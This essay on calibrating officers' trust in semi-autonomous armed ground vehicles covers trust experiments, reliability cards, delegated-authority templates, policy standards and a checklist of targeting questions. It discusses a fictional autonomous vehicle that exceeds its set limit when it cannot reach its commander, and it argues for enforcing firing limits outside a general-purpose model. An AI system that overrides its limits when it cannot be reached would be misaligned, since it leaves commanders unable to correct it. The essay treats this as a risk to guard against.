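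Giving way to the unit is sometimes sensible. Suppose the captain and the unit must each label images like this one "carrier" or "tractor", and the two vehicles are equally common. The captain is right 70% of the time and the unit 90%, each is equally accurate on both vehicles, and their mistakes are independent. The unit is right and the captain wrong in 27% of cases (0.9 × 0.3), and the reverse is true in 7% (0.7 × 0.1), so the unit is right in 79% of their disagreements. If the unit is right only half the time overall, as the robot was, this falls to 30%. The captain should give way only if the unit is more accurate than she is in the conditions they face.

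Participants had no way to find out how accurate the robot was. In the second experiment, they rated its task ability 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. They had been told in the robot's introduction that it could make mistakes, so a general warning evidently isn't enough.

Their confidence was no more reliable as a guide. It rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale when the robot agreed with them, even though the agreement was random. An officer who feels surer because the unit agrees with her should first ask whether the unit tends to be right about such images.

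The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, Holbrook and colleagues found no difference between a life-size robot in the room and a projection of it on a screen. In the second, people reversed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65.1% with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. Removing a friendly voice from combat units could therefore leave most of the overtrust in place.

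The participants were not officers, and they had to remember symbols that flashed past, whereas a captain can look again, ask the operator or move the second unit. The researchers did not intend the task to reproduce military target identification. People relied heavily on a robot whose advice was worthless, but the experiments included no accurate robot, so we can't tell how much more they would have relied on one.

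### Good gunnery and little trust at Fort Carson

Soldiers using real vehicles have shown nearly the opposite pattern. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) studied 12 soldiers from one platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Four worked in crewed control vehicles. The other eight formed four crews that drove the armed robotic vehicles and aimed their weapons.

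Each of the four crews received scores for seven live-fire engagements, each worth up to 100 points, with 70 needed to qualify. The crews qualified in 23 of the 28 engagements. Two crews qualified every time and a third failed once. The least experienced crew qualified in only three of its seven, mainly because it was slow to identify and destroy targets.

Trust was low despite these results. On a scale from 1 to 7, the soldiers who drove the robotic vehicles rated their trustworthiness 1.57 on average, and the gunners rated it 3.50. Both groups' averages were below the neutral score of 4 on all four questions, which also covered intelligence, safety and autonomous capability.

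The two findings are consistent because the soldiers did many tasks by hand. A crew that aims and drives manually can shoot well without learning much about the software, so its gunnery score mostly measures the crew's own skill. The vehicles also had technical problems and, for safety, could travel only slowly in autonomous mode, so a soldier in a hurry had good reason to take over.

Brewer and colleagues do not report how often the autonomous functions failed, so we cannot tell whether the soldiers trusted them too little and needed better training. Low trust would be well calibrated if the prototype was unreliable. The researchers expect trust to grow with better reliability and more practice. Growth that comes from better reliability would be welcome, but practice should also be able to lower trust if the vehicle keeps failing.

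The gunners thought the autonomous driving was poor, although they never used it. The researchers suggest the gunners may have picked up this opinion from the drivers. If so, when an operator tells the captain that a unit is hopeless at night, she should ask whether he has seen this himself or heard it from someone else. The study is too small to show how common such secondhand opinions are.

### Trust and workload in simulators

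Simulators allow more repetitions and let researchers set the difficulty. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, used a simulator that ran the real software of Wingman, a US Army project on armed robotic vehicles. The final data cover 12 pairs of West Point cadets. In each pair, one cadet drove and the other handled the weapon, while a retired master gunner played their commander. The cadets had five minutes of instruction and 55 minutes with the system in all.

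Each pair did a practice run and two exercises of five engagements each. Targets stayed visible for 100 seconds in the first exercise and for 50 seconds, the Army's standard, in the second. The cadets qualified in 27 of 60 engagements in the first exercise and 31 of 60 in the second. Their average scores for readiness, confidence and trust were mostly between 5.3 and 5.8 out of 7. Trust in the weapon's autonomy was lower, at 4.42 among those who handled the weapon and 4.63 among the drivers.

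After less than an hour, cadets who failed to qualify about half the time rated the weapon's software above neutral, whereas the more successful soldiers at Fort Carson rated their vehicles poorly. The questions and vehicles differed, so the ratings aren't directly comparable. One likely reason for the gap is that real prototypes break down in ways a simulator leaves out. Officers trained only in simulators may therefore trust the units too much. Other researchers with US Army funding studied the difference between the two settings in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026).

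Pairs that hit their targets sooner in the second exercise also tended to trust the weapon's autonomy more. The correlation between time to hit and trust was −0.63, but with only 12 pairs the reported p-value was 0.06, just above the usual threshold for significance. Schaefer and colleagues suggest that using the system successfully creates trust in it. That may be so, but skilful pairs may also have performed better and felt more positive about everything. If Schaefer and colleagues are right, quick hits may also raise an officer's trust in the software's choice of targets, even though they are no evidence that it chooses well.

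The study also shows why workload needs more than one measure. Cadets who handled the weapon reported a higher workload than the drivers, yet the drivers had higher heart rates throughout. The researchers thought the drivers might be more alert and carry a heavier mental load, but this is hard to reconcile with the cadets' own reports. Wrist sensors are unreliable when the wrist moves, and the researchers present these measurements as exploratory. The study does not establish which cadets had less attention to spare.

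The same doubt applies to the steady workload ratings in the Army Research Laboratory's study of September 2026. The 13 soldiers may have learned to divide the work well, or they may have gradually stopped checking the machines' outputs. The published account gives no trust ratings and no count of wrong outputs the soldiers accepted, so the study offers little help with calibrating trust. Military Times also reports that another study from the same laboratory, on autonomous reconnaissance, listed trust between soldiers and robots among the subjects needing more research.

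Workload also affects trust, because an officer can check only as many proposals as her crew has time to review. Short-handed crews, like the cavalry platoon that DVIDS described, will probably rely on software more than they would choose to.

### Showing what the unit is doing and why

One way to help officers is to have the unit display more about its own operation. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation-awareness-based transparency model, which sorts this information into three levels that follow the perception, understanding and prediction in Endsley's definition of situation awareness.

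Level 1 covers the unit's current action and its goal. On the captain's screen it might read "halted, observing vehicle by barn, proposing it as a target". Level 2 gives the reasons and constraints, for example "hull shape and engine heat match a troop carrier; tarpaulin hides the wheels". Level 3 gives predictions and their uncertainty, such as "30% chance of another vehicle type; clear view likely from 200 metres east". The level 3 entry is probably the most useful, because she can use it to decide what to do about her doubt.

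In an experiment published in 2016, Joseph Mercado and colleagues had participants direct several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, software recommended one plan and offered a second as a fallback. The recommended plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because the software lacked information, such as a change in the commander's intent. As the display showed more of the software's reasoning and predictions, participants chose better between the plans and trusted the software more, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload.

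The better choices matter most here. The software was wrong more than a third of the time, so higher trust alone would have been a poor result.

In a later experiment, reported in the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), people watched soldiers work with a small ground robot that sometimes misread a situation. After viewers saw it make a mistake, they trusted it less and expected it to be less reliable, even when it had displayed its reasoning. Their opinion of it recovered only slowly as it worked without further errors.

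This is partly reassuring for calibrating trust, though it may disappoint designers who want soldiers to accept robots. An explanation that made people overlook a mistake would be worse than no explanation. The slow recovery of trust is more of a problem, because a single error may be weak evidence about a unit that has been right hundreds of times.

### Explanations and figures for imperfect identification aids

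Experiments with aids that help soldiers spot or identify people resemble the captain's decision more closely. In three studies published in 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had students look at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, and decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted it at first, but after they saw it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable aid.

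The researchers then told some students why the aid might make mistakes. These students trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. Understanding the cause of an error apparently made it seem less serious. An instructor who explains that the unit confuses tarpaulins with armour may therefore leave the class more trusting than before.

Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands had more success with a plain statement of reliability. Their 2009 experiment simulated a device that sends a query to transponders carried by friendly soldiers. If no valid answer comes back, the device reports "unknown", which may mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken. Half of the 24 participants were told how reliable the device was, and they adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the others did when its reliability changed.

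Both sets of experiments used simple tasks, and neither tested officers who command armed vehicles. Together, their results support giving officers reliability figures along with any explanation, because an explanation alone can make people rely more on an aid whether it is good or bad.

### A training sequence

The US military is still working out how to measure calibrated trust in weapons. In 2023 the Pentagon set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe the role of the Army's Armaments Center, which was to develop standards for testing and measuring such trust in weapons that use AI. The four steps below are a proposal that draws on the experiments, and all the figures in the steps are invented.

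Training should include examples of the unit's failures, because ordinary exercises may not produce enough of them. If 98% of a unit's proposals are correct and an officer sees 30 in a course, she has a 55% chance of never seeing a wrong one. Instructors should therefore collect failures from test records, including some where the software reported high confidence.

The officer judges each image on her own before seeing the software's answer, and then learns the correct answer. This gives her a record of her own accuracy, which she needs when she and the unit disagree. The set should also contain correct proposals made in the same conditions. Otherwise she may react as the Fort Sill students did and dismiss a unit that is usually right.

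Training should state the unit's reliability separately for each condition, because an average can hide the cases that matter most. The figures below give the share of the unit's proposals that proved correct in testing, with a plausible range for the true rate given the sample.

| Condition | Correct proposals | Share correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, vehicle in the open | 190 of 200 | 95% | 91–98% |
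| Daylight, vehicle partly hidden | 42 of 60 | 70% | 57–81% |
| Dusk, vehicle under a tarpaulin | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| All conditions | 238 of 270 | 88% | 84–92% |

A captain who knows only the 88% figure would rely too much on the unit at dusk. The last column also shows only ten cases involving tarpaulins, which are too few to distinguish a useful unit from a bad one.

The captain also needs to know what the percentage refers to. Suppose the software recognises 90% of carriers and wrongly labels 10% of tractors as carriers. In a farming village with 10 carriers and 90 tractors, it would propose nine carriers and nine tractors. The maker could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, yet half of the proposals would be wrong. The figures on the captain's card should come from places with a similar mix of vehicles, or an instructor should work out the effect of the difference.

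Instructors should test an officer's reliance on the unit in a simulated mission, because a questionnaire about trust can't measure it. The officer handles radio calls and keeps track of the lieutenant while judging the unit's proposals, and the instructor knows which proposals are correct. The instructor counts the wrong proposals she approves and the correct ones she rejects, and notes whether she spends longer checking when conditions get worse. Comparing her results with and without the unit's advice shows whether she does better with it.

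Testing whether an officer can spot the unit's wrong proposals takes many cases. If she rejects all 30 wrong proposals in a test, her true rate of approving them could still be nearly 10%. The test should also vary how often the unit is wrong, because an officer who notices that half the proposals are bad will check harder than she would after a week of good ones. Some sessions should contain long runs of correct proposals before a wrong one. How much she can check in a real engagement depends on the approval procedure and the time available, but she should at least have shown that she can spot a bad proposal when she has time to look.

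If an officer does badly in training, the remedy depends on the mistake. An officer who approves the unit's wrong proposals in poor light needs more practice with images taken in poor light. One who rejects good proposals may need to see the unit's record, or may have noticed a fault that the testers missed, so the instructor should ask for her reasons before correcting her.

Officers should repeat this training after every software change. US Directive 3000.09 requires further testing after changes to an autonomous weapon, but that testing doesn't update what the officer has learned about it. An update described in the release notes as "improved vehicle recognition" may raise average accuracy while introducing a new weakness.

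After each update, the testers should rerun the old failures along with fresh cases, and issue a new card with the software version printed on it. Officers should then repeat at least a short form of the reliance test. The captain also needs to know which version each of her units is running, since one may have been in the workshop when the other was updated. If the new version handles tarpaulins correctly but mistakes snow-covered trailers for carriers, an officer who learned on the old one will keep checking the tarpaulins and may approve the trailers.

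## Setting the unit's authority before the mission

An officer who knows what a unit tends to get right can decide what it may do without asking her. She sets this delegated authority before the unit leaves, while she has time to think and to ask battalion questions, because an hour later she may have four people on the radio at once.

The captain can delegate only the authority she has. The weapon's approval may restrict her further than the law of war and the rules of engagement do. The Department of Defense requires US commanders to use each weapon in a way that fits its design, testing and approval. If the Pentagon has approved her units only as semi-autonomous weapons, she can't authorise them to select their own targets, even if the software offers that mode. Three senior Pentagon leaders would first have to approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless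 the deputy secretary waived the review for urgent military need.

A weapon that selects targets under an operator's supervision is exempt from that senior review if it attacks only equipment, and only to defend an uncrewed vehicle on operations. Shooting down drones that dive at an uncrewed ground vehicle could qualify, so an army could allow this long before it lets the same vehicle select a troop carrier as a target. The captain may still forbid it beside a village, where falling bullets could hit people.

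### What she has to decide

The captain states the task's purpose when she assigns it, as she would to a lieutenant. The unit's software may make little use of the purpose, but the operators can use it, and so can whoever takes over if the captain is wounded. If she orders the unit only to "watch the road", it will keep watching after the reason for doing so has gone.

The captain sets one boundary for where the unit may drive and another for where its rounds may land, because a unit inside the first can still hit a house a kilometre outside it. The time window limits how much the situation can change from the one she had in mind. Under US Department of Defense design rules, a weapon should likewise complete each engagement within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise break off or request operator input.

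The effect of naming a type of target, such as "troop carriers", depends on whether a human approves each attack. While a human does, the name only limits which targets the unit proposes. If the unit could fire by itself, it would also choose which troop carriers to attack.

The captain also decides when the unit has to ask. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional officer who sends a wounded soldier to hospital on an autonomous ground vehicle. The vehicle must notify her if a detour adds more than 5% to the travel time, which would be two minutes on a 40-minute journey. A 1% limit would alert her to a 24-second delay, while a 30% limit would let the vehicle lose 12 minutes before she heard of it. Each such trigger also needs a rule for what the vehicle does while it waits for an answer, and the order in the story has none.

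The unit's authority should end automatically. It can end at a fixed hour, when the unit leaves its area, when it loses contact, or when the task has served its purpose. The captain has to specify beforehand what the unit does then, because a vehicle that switches off in the middle of a road creates a new problem.

The last decision is who can change the authority. A sensible rule is that only the captain can widen it, but the operators and the lieutenant can narrow or cancel it. A mistaken cancellation usually does less harm than a mistaken permission to fire, though it can still be dangerous if the lieutenant is counting on the unit to cover him. The captain should also say whether the unit may hand its task on. Hepworth and colleagues envisage a machine that splits its mission into parts and delegates them to other machines. The captain could soon lose track of which armed vehicle holds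 which permission, so she would do well to forbid such delegation unless she has named the recipient.

### A sample authority for a road beside a village

The lieutenant must cross the village road at noon. The captain sends one of her semi-autonomous units to screen the road, which means watching for an approaching enemy and giving early warning without trying to hold ground. She writes an authority for 11:00 and replaces it at 11:43, after civilians appear. The entries are invented.

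| Item | Version 1, from 11:00 | Version 2, from 11:43 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The platoon crosses at 12:00 without meeting an enemy vehicle | The civilians get clear, then the platoon crosses at 12:30 |
| Task | Watch 1.5 km of road east of the village and report every vehicle | Also report how many people are on the road and which way they are going |
| Area | Drive only inside the marked box; no rounds into the village or the clinic's no-fire area | Same limits, and stay 300 m from the people |
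| Time window | Until 13:00 | Until 13:00 |
| Allowed without asking | Choose a route and position, use all sensors, create tracks, propose targets | The same, except that it may not propose targets |
| Targets it may propose | Tanks and troop carriers in full view in daylight, with no possible civilian within 300 m and no civilian vehicle on the road | None |
| Fire | Only at a target that the captain has approved; her approval expires after 60 seconds | None; all earlier approvals are void |
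| Must ask first | Before leaving the box or going within 300 m of a house | No change |
| Lapses | At 13:00, when the platoon is across, or after a restart or lost contact; the unit then holds fire and keeps watching | No change |
| Who can change it | Only the captain can widen it; the operators and the lieutenant can also narrow or cancel it | No change |

The words "in full view in daylight" are there because, on the invented reliability card, the unit did much worse when something hid part of the vehicle. A half-hidden carrier still appears on the map as a track, and the captain can have an operator look at it.

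The 300 metres are the sum of three distances, rounded up. Suppose the weapon can injure people up to 150 metres from the point of impact. A person walking at 5 km/h covers 83 metres in the 60 seconds for which an approval lasts. In the earlier example, the target's true position is within 64 metres of its estimated position nine times in ten. These distances add up to 297 metres. The limits depend on each other, so if the captain let an approval last five minutes, a walker could cover 417 metres and the captain would need a distance of 631 metres. A distance of 300 metres is too short for cars, which cover 667 metres in a minute at 40 km/h, so version 1 rules out proposals whenever a civilian vehicle is on the road.

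At 11:40 about 20 people with handcarts come out of the village onto the road. Version 1 already makes the unit withdraw any proposal within 300 metres of them, which gives the captain time to think. At 4 km/h they need more than 22 minutes to walk the 1.5 kilometres, so they will still be on the road at noon, when the lieutenant's soldiers would arrive among them. The captain postpones the crossing and stops all proposals.

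Version 1 doesn't take effect again when the camera stops detecting people, since they may have lain down in a ditch. The captain has to look at a wide image and issue the permission again. Until she does, the unit can only track an enemy carrier that comes down the road. The lieutenant bears part of the resulting risk, so he should hear about the change at once.

### What the policy standards require

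Official standards are much less specific about such choices. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Department of Defense does not define "appropriate". Just Security notes that in 2016 US diplomats at the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail.

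The detailed requirements that accompany the phrase are more useful to the captain. The weapon has to work against an enemy who takes countermeasures. Its screen must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The military also has to certify that its operators can exercise the required judgment. These rules still leave much undefined. The Pentagon wants the risk of unintended engagements reduced to "acceptable levels", but adds that this doesn't mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging.

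In 2022, alongside its Defence AI Strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence stated that it opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. A person could provide this involvement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. The British text is more explicit than the American one that a commander's involvement may come before the attack.

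In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to all military AI, including software that schedules repairs. Members are to use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase also used in the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, and to keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO doesn't specify whether a person must look at each target.

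Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and no single definition has won general agreement. Hepworth and colleagues report four elements that recur in the literature: the operator has the training and information to decide well; the operator can intervene and has enough time to understand what is happening; the weapon is predictable and reliable; and a system of accountability covers the weapon's whole life.

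The standards disagree mainly about whether human judgement can come before the target appears, as an authority looser than the sample shows. Suppose the captain lets a unit fire on any troop carrier that enters a marked kilometre of road between 11:00 and 13:00, and she doesn't see the images. US policy could allow this if the senior officials had approved the weapon for it. The British wording seems to allow it, and NATO's principles don't settle whether it is acceptable. The authority would probably fail the test of meaningful human control, because she has no real chance to stop a mistaken attack.

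The American text may already have changed since the White House ordered an update. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December 2026, but the Pentagon had revised a related document that year without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes that document, the targeting doctrine that the US military approved in April. A new chapter on the future foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans currently initiate them. According to the chapter, the speed of war may also require completely autonomous systems.

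That forecast gives the captain no new permission. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but, as NDTV reports, doesn't supply any.

### The UN talks

A treaty could replace some of this vague wording with firm limits. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus, so a few states can block the rest. Before the review conference of November 2026, a group of government experts completed a report with "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called on states to use the report as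 the basis for a binding protocol and to negotiate that protocol within a year. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, also proposed negotiations.

The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker result. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), states agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Activists blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which could be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, therefore insisted that a treaty was still possible. She called the outcome a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

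A month earlier, 163 states had supported negotiations when a UN General Assembly committee considered them, so a large majority wants rules. The majority can't impose rules on the states most likely to build the weapons, and some of the others may eventually negotiate a treaty elsewhere without them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has the most specific proposal. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the others. The restrictions it listed in 2021 include limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use. The captain's authority covers nearly the same categories. But the Red Cross gave the absence of civilians as an example of a suitable situation, and by that standard an autonomous weapon could not be used on a road beside an inhabited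 village, however carefully the captain wrote its limits.

### Mission command for machines

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", in which an officer states her intent and the limits, and the machine works out how to carry out the mission. They think control defeats the purpose of autonomy because it requires an operator to watch the machine closely and be able to step in. An enemy can jam the operator's link, and waiting for a human slows the machine down. They also point out that armies already assign responsibility through command.

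Jamming is a good reason to let a unit drive without radio contact, since a unit that halts whenever a hill blocks its radio would be little use as a screen. It is a weaker reason to let the unit fire. If the unit can't reach the captain and she hasn't approved the target, it can still hold fire, and whether that is too dangerous depends on who is relying on the unit.

The dispute is partly about which features of mission command a machine can have. In 2020, Robert Bunker assessed armed robots for the Association of the United States Army, using the principles of mission command. He answered "No" for mutual trust, "Yes" for accepting risk, and "Yes and No" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four mixed answers to "Yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They keep the "No" for mutual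 trust because the captain can have confidence in a unit but the unit doesn't trust her. They argue that one-way confidence may be enough if the machine is reliable and humans oversee it.

Their evidence for the new answers is thin. It comes largely from the story about the wounded soldier, which they wrote themselves, so they could give the vehicle whatever understanding their argument needed. They also concede that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side, and that nobody has measured or even defined the machine's side. This fits Bunker's answer of "Yes and No" better than their "Yes".

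A lieutenant who trusts his captain will tell her when he thinks her plan is bad or hasn't understood it. He may also depart from an order, expecting her to support him if he had good reasons. An autonomous unit has no such trust, and it reports only the doubts that its designers gave it a way to detect. Required reports can partly replace that trust, though mostly for problems that somebody expected.

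The story shows the difficulty with initiative. A fallen tree blocks the vehicle's route, and the detour would add 7% to the journey, which is over the limit. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, so it takes the detour, and she approves this afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues count this as disciplined initiative. It was probably the right choice for a vehicle carrying a patient. But if an armed unit could exceed its firing limits whenever it had no contact and the purpose seemed to require it, those limits would be weakest when nobody could correct the unit. The researchers don't propose this, but they also don't say which limits a machine may treat as flexible, so the captain would have to mark them herself. She could mark a travel time as flexible, but not the boundary around the clinic.

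Predictability is another point of conflict. Hepworth and colleagues accept that nobody may be able to predict what such a machine does in every circumstance, and want to shape its decisions with constraints and preferences like those that bind its commander. The Red Cross would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wants weapons to function as anticipated. The two approaches are compatible if the unit's route through a wood is unpredictable but what it can shoot at is predictable. A unit that chooses targets by interpreting its commander's purpose would be much harder to reconcile with either rule.

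Treating machines as subordinates can also mislead the people around them. Hepworth and colleagues describe a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might think it likes him, when the cause is a software quirk that gives extra weight to familiar data. Yet the same researchers would give robots the equivalent of a rank to show what each is fit to do. People could easily take a rank to mean that the machine has judgement it lacks. The captain would learn more from a card listing the machine's permissions and test results.

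### Advance control directives

The philosopher Kate Devitt had used the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a different arrangement. She reasoned that some actions happen too fast, or over too long a period, for a person to decide well at the time. The commander could instead decide beforehand and record the decision in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive in which a patient writes down which treatments she would want if she could no longer speak for herself. Hepworth and colleagues describe the document as a set of well-bounded actions that an autonomous system may take across a range of scenarios.

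For the road, such a directive might read: "If an enemy troop carrier crosses the stream bridge towards the platoon before 12:30, and no possible civilian is within 300 metres, the unit may fire up to three rounds at it." An order in the style of mission command might be: "Keep enemy vehicles away from the platoon until it is across, and do not endanger civilians." The directive leaves much less for the machine to decide. The battalion's legal adviser can also check its specific terms in advance, and it records what the captain decided and when. Under current US policy, acting on either order without asking would require an approved autonomous weapon.

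Research on advance medical directives should lower expectations of how well a unit can apply a captain's instructions to new cases. In a trial published in 2001, Peter Ditto and colleagues studied 401 older outpatients, each of whom had a relative or friend who would decide for them if necessary. Some patients filled in a directive, and some also discussed it with that person. Neither step made the other person significantly better at predicting which treatments the patient would want in a given illness. So even someone who knows the writer of a directive well and has discussed it with her may not apply it to a new case as she would. Unlike a patient who can no longer communicate, though, the captain can usually still answer questions.

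### The cases nobody wrote down

The obvious objection to setting authority in advance is that nobody can foresee the cases that matter. Suppose an enemy carrier crosses the bridge with a white sheet tied to its gun because the crew want to surrender. The carrier meets every condition in the directive, since it belongs to the enemy, is heading towards the platoon and has no civilians nearby, but attacking people who are clearly surrendering would be a war crime. The captain can add an exception for white flags. She might then think of a captured carrier with her own side's soldiers in it, or one full of wounded prisoners. The possible cases multiply quickly, since even ten yes-or-no facts about a scene give 1,024 combinations.

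The usual reply, to forbid whatever the authority doesn't expressly allow, works only when the software can tell that a case is new. If a vehicle of an unlisted type appears, the unit holds fire and asks. But the surrendering crew and a tractor mistaken for a carrier both look to the software like cases the captain foresaw, so the unit has no reason to ask about either.

Mission command is supposed to handle such cases better, because a subordinate who knows the purpose can fill the gaps. A lieutenant would see the white sheet and understand that the carrier no longer threatened his platoon. Whether an autonomous unit would reach the same conclusion depends on how well it understands the purpose, which nobody yet knows how to measure. The objection therefore applies to meaningful human command at least as strongly as to the advance directive. Anyone who reads the directive can see its gaps,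 but gaps in a unit's understanding of intent may show only after it has fired.

Gaps in the written conditions matter more as engagements and units multiply. Suppose no officer would want to attack one in 50 of the vehicles that meet the conditions, and the officer's exceptions catch four out of five of these. That leaves one in 250, so the chance of at least one such attack over 100 engagements is about 33%. Forty lieutenants would make different mistakes, but if a brigade copies the same template to 40 units, all 40 have the same omission.

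Advance decisions are safer when the target and its surroundings are more predictable. When Ukrainian drones attacked Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could then adjust their flight and strike even after losing the radio signal. The risks of misidentifying a target or harming civilians are lower on a military airfield than on a village road at midday, because a parked bomber is hard to confuse with a tractor and civilians seldom walk across the airfield.

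The captain should therefore rely most on limits that hold even when the software misreads the scene. Misreading a white sheet or a tarpaulin can't change the hour at which authority ends, the number of rounds in the gun or the arc through which the turret can turn. These limits don't make a bad shot lawful, but they restrict where and how often one can happen. Limits such as "no civilians within 300 metres" depend on the same camera and classifier that may have made the mistake, so they need a human check.

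However well the captain states a limit, it is useful only if the software keeps to it. Whether software will keep to its limits is also a question for general-purpose AI models, which are very different from the software that drives a vehicle. According to Just Security, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic argued in February 2026 over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. If an army builds a general-purpose model into a unit, it should enforce the limits on fire outside the model, for example with a lock on the gun that the model cannot change.

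## Deciding whether to fire on a target the unit proposes

A lock on the gun only prevents it from firing until the captain releases it, so she still has to decide whether to fire on the vehicle by the barn. She can break that decision into the seven questions below, which are a proposed order for working through the requirements of the law, the rules of engagement and the unit's delegated authority. The unit holds fire while any answer is unfavourable or unknown. If an enemy is already shooting at the lieutenant, the captain has less time for the questions but still has to answer them.

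### Seven questions in order

She first checks how old the track is. The unit has to tell her when it last saw the target and look again just before she decides. Suppose it last saw the vehicle 40 seconds ago. The vehicle is parked, but a person can walk 56 metres in that time, perhaps from the nearest house into the barn. If the unit can't look again because a hill has cut the radio link, she can use the track only to direct another sensor there.

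The captain next has to make a positive identification. She needs a close image of the features that distinguish a carrier from a tractor, such as a hull or a gun, and some reason to think the vehicle belongs to the enemy, since both armies may use the same type. Her rules of engagement set how certain she has to be. Sylvia (2025), writing about Gaza, points out that with accurate systems, a high threshold reduces civilian deaths from misidentification across a campaign, while a low one could make the campaign effectively indiscriminate. With the tarpaulin in the way, the captain can't meet a high threshold, so she leaves the vehicle on the map as a suspected carrier and sends the second unit to look from the east. If she still doubts whether a person is a civilian, Additional Protocol I requires her to treat that person as one.

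The software may repeat its mistake with higher confidence when given a sharper image, so the captain also wants evidence that doesn't come from the software. This could be a scout's report of seeing soldiers climb out of the vehicle, or a radio message intercepted from that spot. A report from the second unit is weaker evidence because it uses an identical classifier, and a relayed copy of an earlier report adds no evidence, so she needs to know where each report originated. If the software is the only source, she can judge the raw image herself before reading the software's label. This check is only partly independent because she relies on the same camera.

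She then asks who else is there. The unit can mark the people its camera detects, but not those behind a barn wall, so she could easily mistake a display without markers for an empty farmyard. The unit should therefore shade the areas it hasn't seen and report how long it has been watching. After 40 seconds of watching, the captain knows almost nothing about the inside of the barn. She should assume that somebody may be in it and keep a camera on the door. She also checks when the lieutenant's position last updated.

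The captain must judge for herself whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The unit can report how many people are in view, how far away the weapon can injure them and which buildings are within that distance. It has no figure for the military advantage, which depends on whether the carrier threatens the lieutenant's crossing or is out of fuel. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 studies from 2013 to 2023 and reported that no practical method yet existed for imitating this kind of qualitative assessment. Without an estimate of the harm, the captain can't weigh it against the military advantage and shouldn't approve the strike. She may be able to reduce the harm by using a smaller weapon or waiting for the vehicle to drive away from the barn.

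The captain checks whether she has the authority to approve the attack late in the process because that depends on the earlier answers. She may be free to attack a carrier in an open field but not one beside a house, or battalion may have reserved for itself the decision on any attack that could harm civilians. The unit has to show which version of its limits and boundaries it has loaded. If that version is out of date, she updates it before going further. If the target is outside her authority, she sends the proposal and the evidence to battalion.

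Finally, she asks whether she can stop the attack after ordering it, because the law may require her to call it off. To do so, she needs a working link and a weapon that can still be stopped. A machine gun can cease fire at once, but nobody can recall rounds already fired, and an ordinary artillery shell fired from 15 kilometres away is in flight for more than half a minute. If the link is unreliable, she can limit the unit to one short burst or give the target to a human crew with a clear view. Any objection from the unit would also need an answer before anyone fired.

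### How many proposals are right

The sequence is easy to follow when there is only one vehicle and the enemy leaves enough time. It gets harder as the number of proposals grows, and most of them may be wrong even when the detector is good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the captain's units pass 1,000 objects during an advance, of which 20 are enemy vehicles. The detector finds 94% of the enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 3% of everything else. An independent second check then passes 94% of the correctly flagged vehicles and 10% of the false alarms.

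| Stage | Enemy vehicles | Other objects | Share that are enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the units pass | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Proposed by the detector | 18.8 | 29.4 | 39% |
| Also passed by the second check | 17.7 | 2.9 | 86% |

The unit proposes about 48 objects as targets, and 29 of them are tractors, cars or sheds. An officer who approved them all would attack more harmless objects than enemy vehicles. This happens even though the detector rarely mistakes a harmless object for an enemy vehicle, because there are 49 harmless objects for every enemy vehicle.

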